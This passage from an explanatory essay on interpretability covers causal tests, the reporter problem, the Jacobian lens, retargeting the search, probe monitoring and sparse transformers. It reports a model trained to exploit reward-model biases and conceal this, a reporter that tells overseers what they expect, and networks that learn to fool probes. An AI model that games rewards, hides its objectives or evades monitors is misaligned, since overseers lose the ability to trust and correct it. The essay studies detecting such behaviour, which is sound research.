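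1. Write down an algorithm that the network might follow, and choose one of its variables.
2. Run the network on a second input, and record the part of its activations that supposedly holds the variable.
3. Run the network on the first input, but replace that part of its activations with the recorded values.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

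The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements in which the network and the algorithm agree.

For example, a small network can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and anything above 0.5 counts as true.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
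| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings of h₁ fit the table. In the first, h₁ means "at least one input is 1", with both 1 and 2 counting as true, and h₂ means "both inputs are 1". The network then returns true if h₁ is true and h₂ is false. In the second, h₁ already holds the answer, with 1 meaning true and both 0 and 2 meaning false.

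An interchange intervention distinguishes the two readings. For the inputs 1 and 1, h₁ is 2. If we insert that value while the network processes 0 and 1, the output becomes 2 − 0 = 2, or true. The first reading predicts this result, while the second predicts false. The first reading also correctly predicts the output for every other replacement of h₁ or h₂.

Replacing a network's activations can create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. Suppose one activation is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. A second activation is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would affect later layers. An analyst suspects that the network represents the concept along the diagonal between the two activations. The analyst measures the component along that diagonal when the activations are (1, 0) and inserts it into a run where they are (0, 0). The activations become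 (0.5, 0.5). The second is no longer 0, so the output changes, and the analyst may conclude that the network uses the concept. Makelov and others (2024) call cases like this interpretability illusions. Sutter and colleagues note a reply by Wu and others, who argue that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and depend on what one means by a cause.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

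More than one explanation can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to check candidate explanations exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate that fits its activity, as both readings of h₁ do in the table above. They found an average of 535.8 such labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

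They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their variables. One algorithm checks that at least one of the inputs a and b is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks separately whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and returns true if either holds. Both algorithms matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, and there were 159 ways to place them among its neurons. So the causal test excluded many explanations but left more than one.

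As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which rule out few explanations. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They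 did not count explanations in language models, where exhaustive search is impossible.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network's output can use any explanation that works reliably. But someone who wants to know the network's concepts has to choose between "at least one input" and "a without b", and in these experiments more than one explanation remained even after keeping only the simplest.

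### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues worked with neurons directly. When a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers first train an invertible map that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They replace the values of some coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. They usually allow only rotations and reflections, which relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function.

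They proved that a perfect match then always exists between a network and an algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
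5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

The match covers every replacement that uses values from actual inputs. The proof depends mainly on the second assumption. If a layer's activations identify the input, the map can turn each coordinate into something like a serial number for the whole input, so any one coordinate contains enough information to compute any variable in the algorithm. After a replacement, the serial numbers no longer all identify the same input, so the layer is in a state that no input produces. The map can convert that state into any unused activations, and by the third assumption some of these lead to the output that the algorithm requires. The map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer itself and convert the state into activations that produce it.

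Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from a limited number of examples, so they tried to learn one. Their first network had three layers of 16 units. It received two pairs of items and had to output true if both pairs contained matching items or neither did, and false otherwise. They tested how well each layer fitted an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, the early layers fitted much better than the third. With flexible nonlinear maps, all three fitted almost perfectly. The difference between layers therefore depended on the choice of map, so it wasn't reliable evidence of where the network stores its variables. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80 percent accuracy.

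One algorithm requires the network to hold the first item itself until the final step, and its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. When the researchers used only 1,000 training examples, a nonlinear map could fit those examples with more than 99 percent accuracy. They conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for the full task. So in practice, not every algorithm can yet be matched to every network.

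The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Nonlinear maps also worked on untrained models of every size. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

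An untrained model can pass because the test measures only the model's outputs after a replacement. The map determines which activations the later layers receive, so it can make them produce the right name even if the model would never have produced that name on its own.

In these tests, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that had not appeared in training, the match with the untrained model disappeared. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names is therefore a practical way to tell a map that has memorized its examples from one that has found something in the network, but it can't rule out a map that has learned a general rule of its own, as the multiplying probe did. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model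 did on the task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that linear maps may also learn some of the task.

### The reporter problem

Testing on new examples works only if someone can label them correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, is about cases nobody can label. Its main example is a vault that contains a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to do this well it may have to keep track of what happens to the diamond. The owners train a second model, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the network's activations, but they can label only the cases they can judge.

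Two different reporters fit these labels. One finds the network's information about the diamond and translates it into an answer. The other predicts what a person watching the camera would say. If the camera shows the truth in all 10,000 training examples, both reporters score 100 percent. If a thief then takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the second answers that it is still there.

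More labels of the same kind don't help. Labels for cases where the deception succeeds make things worse, because people would mark the missing diamond as present, and training would penalize the reporter that correctly reports it missing.

Preferring the simpler reporter isn't safe either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that translating the network's knowledge may become more complicated as its model of the world becomes less like ours, while predicting what a person would say doesn't have to. Simplicity also doesn't identify the right linear probe. If the network has one direction for "the diamond is there" and another for "the camera shows the diamond", a probe for either is equally simple, and both fit the labels.

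An unsupervised method doesn't need labels, but its result can still be ambiguous. Burns and others (2023) searched for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, without labeling which statements are true. But a person's opinions can also be consistent in this way, so the search may find a direction that represents what a person would say instead of what is true.

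A causal test could help if the network predicts something besides the camera's picture. Suppose it also predicts whether an alarm triggered by lifting the diamond off its stand will sound. Changing the network's variable for the diamond should change that prediction, but changing its variable for the picture should not. The analyst must know of a consequence like this, which depends on the diamond but not on the picture, and the thief may have tampered with the alarm as well.

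### Turning activations into words

Some decoders use a language model to describe activations in sentences. They are open to the reporter problem, because a language model can write a plausible description from its general knowledge, whatever the activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that involves no labels and no separate describing model. Their Jacobian lens, which also supplied the word directions in the swapping experiment described earlier, lists the words that a set of activations tends to make a model say, either immediately or later:

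1. Measure how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the model's final activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. Multiply the activations by J, and apply the model's own last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

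The average removes effects specific to one text. An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix and applies the model's last step directly, which gives poor results in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a map for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on problems with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer, as one would expect if the trained map does some of the remaining computation itself.

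The main checks of the Jacobian lens were interventions on Anthropic's Claude models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens's readout of the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the activations' components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

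The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which each exchange worked. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model hadn't yet computed the answer. Exchanging France for China also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as it should if the direction represents the country. Across 16 kinds of question, however, this kind of exchange worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only faintly present in the readout before the exchange, especially numbers.

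They also built directions for the unspoken concepts without the lens and, as in the earlier swapping experiment, split each into a small part that the lens could read and the rest. Exchanging the readable part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the rest. When they held the readable part at its normal value, exchanging the rest changed the answer in 6 percent. The lens therefore finds much of what affects the answers to these questions, though the result doesn't extend to everything the model does.

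In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in every task, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model is using the concept for a given task.

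A word's absence from the readout is equally hard to interpret. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked a question that required the count. The model must have had some information about line length in both cases. The lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic form finds only concepts that have a single-token name.

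Models with planted objectives provide a different check, because the researchers know what the readout should contain. One such model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and neither word appeared in the logit lens's output at the same positions in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

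### Chess concepts without a name

A list of words can't describe a concept that people don't yet have. Schut looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The four stages of the work are deciding what a good explanation should achieve, finding a concept in the network, verifying that it influences the network's behaviour, and translating it into a form that people can use.

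AlphaZero considers many sequences of moves before it plays, so its own choices can take the place of human labels. Schut and her collaborators paired the sequence that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it had considered and judged to be worse. They then searched for a direction v such that

v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻

for each pair, where h⁺ is the activations for a position in the preferred sequence and h⁻ is those for the matching position in the worse one. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours directions that involve few neurons.

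Such a direction could still reflect an accident of the positions the researchers used. To test for this, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each candidate concept. They kept the concept if training brought the weaker version's moves in new positions closer to those of the full program. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than activations from human games did. A concept that passes this second test is more likely to be new to people, but strong players may know a concept that rarely appears in recorded games.

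Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved a new set. All four did better on the new set. With so few players, practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the improvement, but the result is still good evidence that people can learn something from a direction in a network that nobody had named beforehand. The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition, so they may have acquired AlphaZero's concept or a different one that leads to the same moves in those positions, and their scores would be the same either way.

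## What alignment plans need from each claim

The grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's chess concepts without having shared them beforehand. Plans for making AI systems safe often depend on more than people being able to learn a network's concepts. The plans differ in which of the five conditions they need: the network's state determines the concept's value (determination), the network uses that value, the encoding is stable, a reader can find the encoding, and the reader can recognize which concept it represents.

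### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a plan that depends on both convergence and readout. Many alignment proposals are complicated and would work better with good interpretability tools. Wentworth argued that people who had such tools could skip the complications and align a system directly:

1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as human values or the user's intention.
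2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that its goal is the concept from step 1.

Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. People would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue. *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research strategy, still has retargeting as its last step.

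The plan needs all five conditions for the target concept. It also needs a search process that works for many goals, and a place in the network where someone can write the goal in the format that the search process reads. Suppose the network stores the user's intention as the activations (3, 1), but the search process reads its goal in coordinates rotated by 90 degrees. Copying (3, 1) unchanged would set a different goal, because the right entry is (−1, 3). Wentworth also expects that the target will rarely be a single stored concept. People would probably have to write it as a combination of the system's concepts, so they would need to read many concepts and know how the system combines them.

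Evidence that networks share our concepts of trees or cyclones may not extend to the concepts this plan needs. A commenter on *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the human mind, so they may be natural for people but not for AI systems. Wentworth himself guesses that a system's internal language will express the user's intention more easily than it expresses human values.

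It is also unclear whether trained networks contain a search process of the right kind. *Understanding Search in Transformers*, a research project on small models trained on spatial tasks, aims to find such a process and retarget it. In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems we care about will have one. A system can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans if it can perform only 10¹⁵ operations. It may compare ten plans or a million, but it then depends mostly on generating good candidates, and changing the goal of the comparison doesn't change how the system generates them.

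Wentworth replied that a general search process can generate its own shortcuts. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a helpful guide wherever the start and exit are. Such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. He added that a search process often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that only the outermost call needs a new target. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail in it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks, and he was unsure where concepts would be located in a system like the one Wentworth described.

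Mark Xu, who co-wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, objected that a retargeted system would be much less capable. This objection applies even if convergence and readout both fully succeed. The chess program Stockfish combines search with heuristics for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its table of solved endgames would be useless, and it would need new heuristics for judging moves. Similarly, a system might have the concept of human values and still be bad at predicting how its actions affect them. One reply was that most of the risk comes from generally capable systems, which won't be so highly specialized. Another was that a retargeted system could be inefficient and still good enough if it had few unmodified rivals. Xu thought the lost capability would matter even under moderate competition.

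### An instrument for reading abstractions

Wentworth's pragmascope would read a network's abstractions automatically. It would take a trained network, perhaps along with a simulation or sample of its environment, and output a data structure that represents those abstractions. He described an earlier version in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* as an "abstraction thermometer".

A thermometer is useful because, when two objects touch, heat flows from the one with the higher reading to the other, whatever they are made of. For the pragmascope, the corresponding regularity would be convergence, meaning that two networks trained on the same environment should give matching readings. Researchers could therefore build a pragmascope without assuming convergence and use it to test for it. If the readings didn't match, each would describe only the network it came from.

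The method would have to find every abstraction in a network without an analyst choosing them in advance, so the first four conditions would have to hold for all of them. The condition on use matters because activations determine far more variables than the network uses, and a method that ignored use would list them all. Recognition can come later, because two networks' readings can be compared without naming the abstractions.

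Nobody has built a pragmascope, and when Wentworth proposed it he did not know what data structure it should output. *The Plan* acknowledges that natural latents explain a good deal about what information a system passes around and much less about how the system represents it. It describes two lines of work. One studies physical systems to find which abstractions suit them. The other trains networks with different architectures on real data and looks for convergence in what they represent and how. Ideally, the second would find a law for how patterns in the data end up inside a network, without anyone first knowing what the patterns are. Someone reading a network would then know where to look and what format to expect, but *The Plan* describes the area as wide open.

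People may also be unable to use the output. *The Plan* observes that nearly all technical diagrams consist of boxes joined by lines, and asks whether all natural high-level descriptions have this form. A commenter suggested that the form reflects the limits of human attention. Methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C because of a vast number of small interactions between molecules. A diagram explaining this two-degree difference would have too many arrows to follow. If some of a network's abstractions are like this, people would be unable to understand them even if a pragmascope found them correctly.

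### Plans that need less

Monitoring a deployed network with a probe requires reading only one concept, such as whether the network is helping to plan a cyberattack. The network must determine the concept's value and encode it stably, and the person monitoring it must be able to find and recognize that encoding. Ideally, the network also uses the value, because a signal it doesn't use can stop matching its behaviour. The plan requires only that this network has something close enough to this concept, not that networks converge in general. Training a network against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the network may learn to change what the probe reads without changing the behaviour the probe was supposed to detect.

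Training from human examples relies more heavily on convergence. People reward good answers and penalize bad ones, hoping that the network learns the concept they had in mind. A finite set of examples always fits many concepts, but if learners tend to form the same ones as people, the network will probably generalize as people would. The network has to represent and use the concept, but nobody has to find it inside the network. However, people can judge the result only by its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that such training may not prevent sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to be aligned. The reporter problem is an example, since the translating reporter and the one that predicts human answers both fit all the labels.

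Learning new science from a model, as Schut did with AlphaZero, requires reading out concepts that people don't already have. In January 2026, the company Goodfire published research on using interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A mistaken readout does less harm in work like this because researchers can test a proposed biomarker on patients. If it predicts the disease, it is useful even if the network never relied on it.

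| Plan | Conditions it needs | Must people and the network share the concept beforehand? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retarget the search | All five, for the target concept | Yes | A general search process and a place to write its goal |
| Pragmascope | All but recognition, for every abstraction | No, but readings are comparable only if networks converge | A standard format for the output |
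| Monitoring with a probe | All but use, for one concept | Yes, for that concept | Labelled examples of the cases that matter |
| Training from human examples | Determination and use | Yes | Examples that rule out similar but wrong concepts |
| Learning new science | Determination, stable encoding and finding | No | A test of the concept against the world, and a way to teach it |

### Whether convergence makes readout cheaper

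Convergence could reduce the number of labelled examples a reader needs. Suppose a dictionary for a weather network has 4,096 directions, each standing for one abstraction that people also have, and the reader wants the one for cyclones. If each labelled example rules out half of the remaining directions, 12 examples are enough, because 2¹² is 4,096. Fitting a weighted sum of 512 activations from scratch takes about 512 examples, even without noise. Convergence can also make the same labelled examples useful for several models, since a readout that works in one network may transfer to another.

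Erik Jenner, who co-wrote the review *Natural Abstractions*, argued in an exchange with Wentworth that if the hypothesis is true, a few examples that activate an abstraction should be enough to identify it. But he added that the reader has to start with a part of the model that is a natural abstraction, so looking at what activates an arbitrary neuron isn't enough.

Trusting a few examples can lead a reader to mislabel a neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to two unrelated features, and that 90 percent of the inputs that activate it show storms and 10 percent show blizzards over sea ice. The chance that ten random examples of these inputs all show storms is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If they do, a reader who believes that every neuron stands for one shared concept will label it "storm" and stop looking, while a reader without that belief might check more examples.

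In the same exchange, Wentworth made the related point that knowing what a network's inputs mean and having its complete circuit can't be enough to interpret its internal computation. Anyone with the network's weights already has both, so if they were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thinks a theory of abstraction will supply what is missing. The current theory would help mostly with recognition. How hard it is to find an encoding depends on how networks store what they learn, and convergence makes finding it easier only if something else has already divided the network into the right parts.

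### The chance of both

Write C for the event that a network has the human concept a plan needs, and R for the event that people can find and read it at acceptable cost. A plan that needs both succeeds with a probability of at most

P(C and R) = P(C) × P(R | C)

where P(R | C) is the chance of readout if the network does have the concept. The formula doesn't assume that convergence and readout are independent.

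Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of convergence, P(C), is 0.8, and the probability of being able to read the relevant part of the network given convergence, P(R | C), is 0.3. The chance of both is 0.24. Someone who assumes that convergence guarantees readout would put it at 0.8, more than three times as high. The error is just as large if convergence helps a great deal. If the chance of readout without convergence were 0.1, convergence would triple it, but the chance of both would still be 0.24.

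With the same numbers, evidence about readout would matter more than evidence about convergence. If new experiments on convergence raised P(C) from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance that both claims hold would rise from 0.24 to about 0.29. If better tools raised P(R | C) from 0.3 to 0.6, that chance would rise to 0.48. For someone who thinks readout is likely and convergence doubtful, evidence about convergence would matter more.

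Retargeting also requires that the system have a general search process and that people can write its goal correctly. If each has an even chance, given that the conditions before it hold, the total falls to 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6 percent. Wentworth's partial answer is that if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search process, a system without one may not be very dangerous, so not every failure of the plan is a disaster. He adds that if natural abstraction fails, interpretability could be impossible, which would defeat many of the more complicated proposals too. These are reasons to judge the plan by the cases where it is needed, but they don't raise the chance of readout in those cases.

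### What partial readout is worth

Shah also objected that retargeting can't make use of incomplete interpretability, while other schemes can. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Even if the debaters could prove only which neurons are active, one could help the judge by pointing out that its opponent is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. Knowing the same few neurons would not let anyone retarget a search. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended partly on this point.

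GraphCast's cyclone feature tracks cyclones only roughly, but a forecaster could still use it as one warning among several. But a search process aimed at preventing whatever activates the feature might ignore some cyclones or prevent harmless weather. A powerful search might also look for states that score well on an imperfect target but have little to do with the concept, much as turning the feature up too far produced an impossible storm. Wentworth accepts much of this. He wrote that retargeting isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because aiming one at a nearly correct target could be fatal. He recommends the plan as a baseline for thinking about the problems it leaves open.

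Some researchers now pursue uses of interpretability that don't require complete understanding. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its interpretability team's move away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. This suggests that a leading team expects more from partial readout in the near term, though it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

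### Concepts that change after someone points to them

Another objection, known as the pointer resolution problem, applies even if retargeting succeeds. An 18th-century altruist deciding whether to eat meat might ask whether animals have souls. The question points vaguely at something the altruist cares about, and a modern listener could connect it to consciousness, the capacity to suffer or moral status. A network may have a similarly vague concept of human values, because networks learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. If people aim the search at that concept, the system may behave well at first. As it learns more, it will have to make the concept more precise, and it could do so in several ways, only one of which people would want.

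A weather network could have the same difficulty. Suppose it learns a single concept of "storm" from a region where all storms are winter gales, and people give it the goal of protecting a coast from storms. When it later learns about tropical cyclones and dust storms, the original encoding doesn't determine whether the goal includes them. So besides being stable from one input to the next, the encoding has to remain stable, or change predictably, as the network keeps learning.

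One reply relies on convergence. If natural abstractions are approximately discrete, as Wentworth claims, a vague concept should sharpen into the nearest natural one, and people's concept should sharpen into the same one. This is more plausible for "storm" than for "human values", where people disagree about how to extend the concept. Wentworth's more practical reply is to repeat the retargeting regularly during training. He also says the system should be competent enough to handle changes in its own concepts. Another suggestion is to include the target in the training signal, so that the network has a reason to learn the concept more precisely. But that requires a good specification of the target before training, and part of the appeal of retargeting was that the network's own concept could replace such a specification.

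### Transformers with few connections

If trained networks are hard to read, developers could train them in ways that make them easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

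Sparse weights address a problem that would remain even with a perfect dictionary of features. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, explains that features in superposition interact through a shared space with too few dimensions, so large weights can appear to connect two features that are never active together. These "interference weights" suggest mechanisms that don't exist. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, but it makes models very expensive to train.

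To test whether the models were easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could perform it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall prediction error. Deleting only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

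The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a reader could perhaps have traced this circuit without knowing the task. A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested was harder to trace. Its main components have 283 connections, and smaller components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

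This second circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so a longer list should dilute the signal and make the model more likely to fail. With two opening brackets, the average would be 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The complete model failed on long nested lists as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that what people learn by reading a sparse model can transfer to an ordinary one, although two models can share a weakness without sharing a mechanism.

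Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They have struggled to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A researcher took about a day to interpret each of three circuits, which the team had picked because they looked simple. Commenting on Leo Gao's forum post about the work, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a handful of neurons. Gao and colleagues leave open the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

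### How much of a sparse model people can read

Circuits for chosen tasks don't show how much of the whole model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights across ordinary text:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write short rules that describe those places, such as "the token follows a verb of speech".
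3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies. A good rule should recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance.
4. Restore the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. This should recover at most 25 percent.
5. Repeat the test on ten new samples of text.

They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all tokens. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on new text |
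|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training text. The difference between them is large, and it would have looked much smaller without the new text. But about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the most readable model still failed the test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

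*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't reflect the model's computations. Pruning finds a small set of parts that can do the task when everything else is frozen, but the intact model may do it differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing activations at their averages is an imperfect test. So people can find a model easier to read and still misunderstand how it works.

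Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse models to read dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that convert activations between the two models at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in another task. The researchers train the sparse model to match the dense one, so this method doesn't rely on the two models converging on their own. They suggest that training a sparse model on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, could be practical even if reading a whole frontier model is not.

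### Choosing where a concept goes

Developers can also decide in advance where a network will learn something. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Training normally computes how every weight should change to reduce the error on an example. Gradient routing multiplies some of these changes by zero, so the example updates only a chosen region of the network.

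If developers route all weather maps with cyclones to 16 of a layer's 512 units, a reader has 16 units to search first. The method doesn't determine how those units encode cyclones, so the reader still has to work that out. The rest of the network can still hold information about cyclones, because units that learn about wind and pressure from other maps will respond to cyclones too. The developers also have to label the relevant data before training, so they can place only concepts they already have and can recognize in examples. The method may suit monitoring for a known danger, but it can't reveal a concept nobody thought to label.

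### Models with named variables

The most direct way to make a concept readable is to write it into the model. A conventional weather model stores the temperature at each point of its grid as a named variable, and its equations define how that variable affects the others. Anyone can look up the value without having to search for it or work out what it represents. Transformers can also be built this way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite Tracr, a tool that converts a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. Every part of the result has a known purpose because the programmer gave it one. This shows that readable transformers exist, but not that training would produce them.

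The drawback is that people have to know the right variables beforehand. Weather forecasting is a favourable case because its physics is well understood, but even there neural networks are now at least as good as models built on physical equations. Nobody has comparable equations for ordinary language or human intentions. People also can't learn a new concept from a model limited to variables they chose.

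Developers could combine the two approaches by training a network whose predictions have to pass through named variables. The names would be reliable only if training kept each variable to its intended meaning. Suppose one variable is meant to hold the temperature to the nearest degree, but the later layers would predict better if they also received information about whether the air was humid. Training could lead the network to store a temperature of 17 degrees as 17.1 on dry days and 17.2 on humid ones. A reader who rounded the number would get the right temperature but miss the information about humidity.
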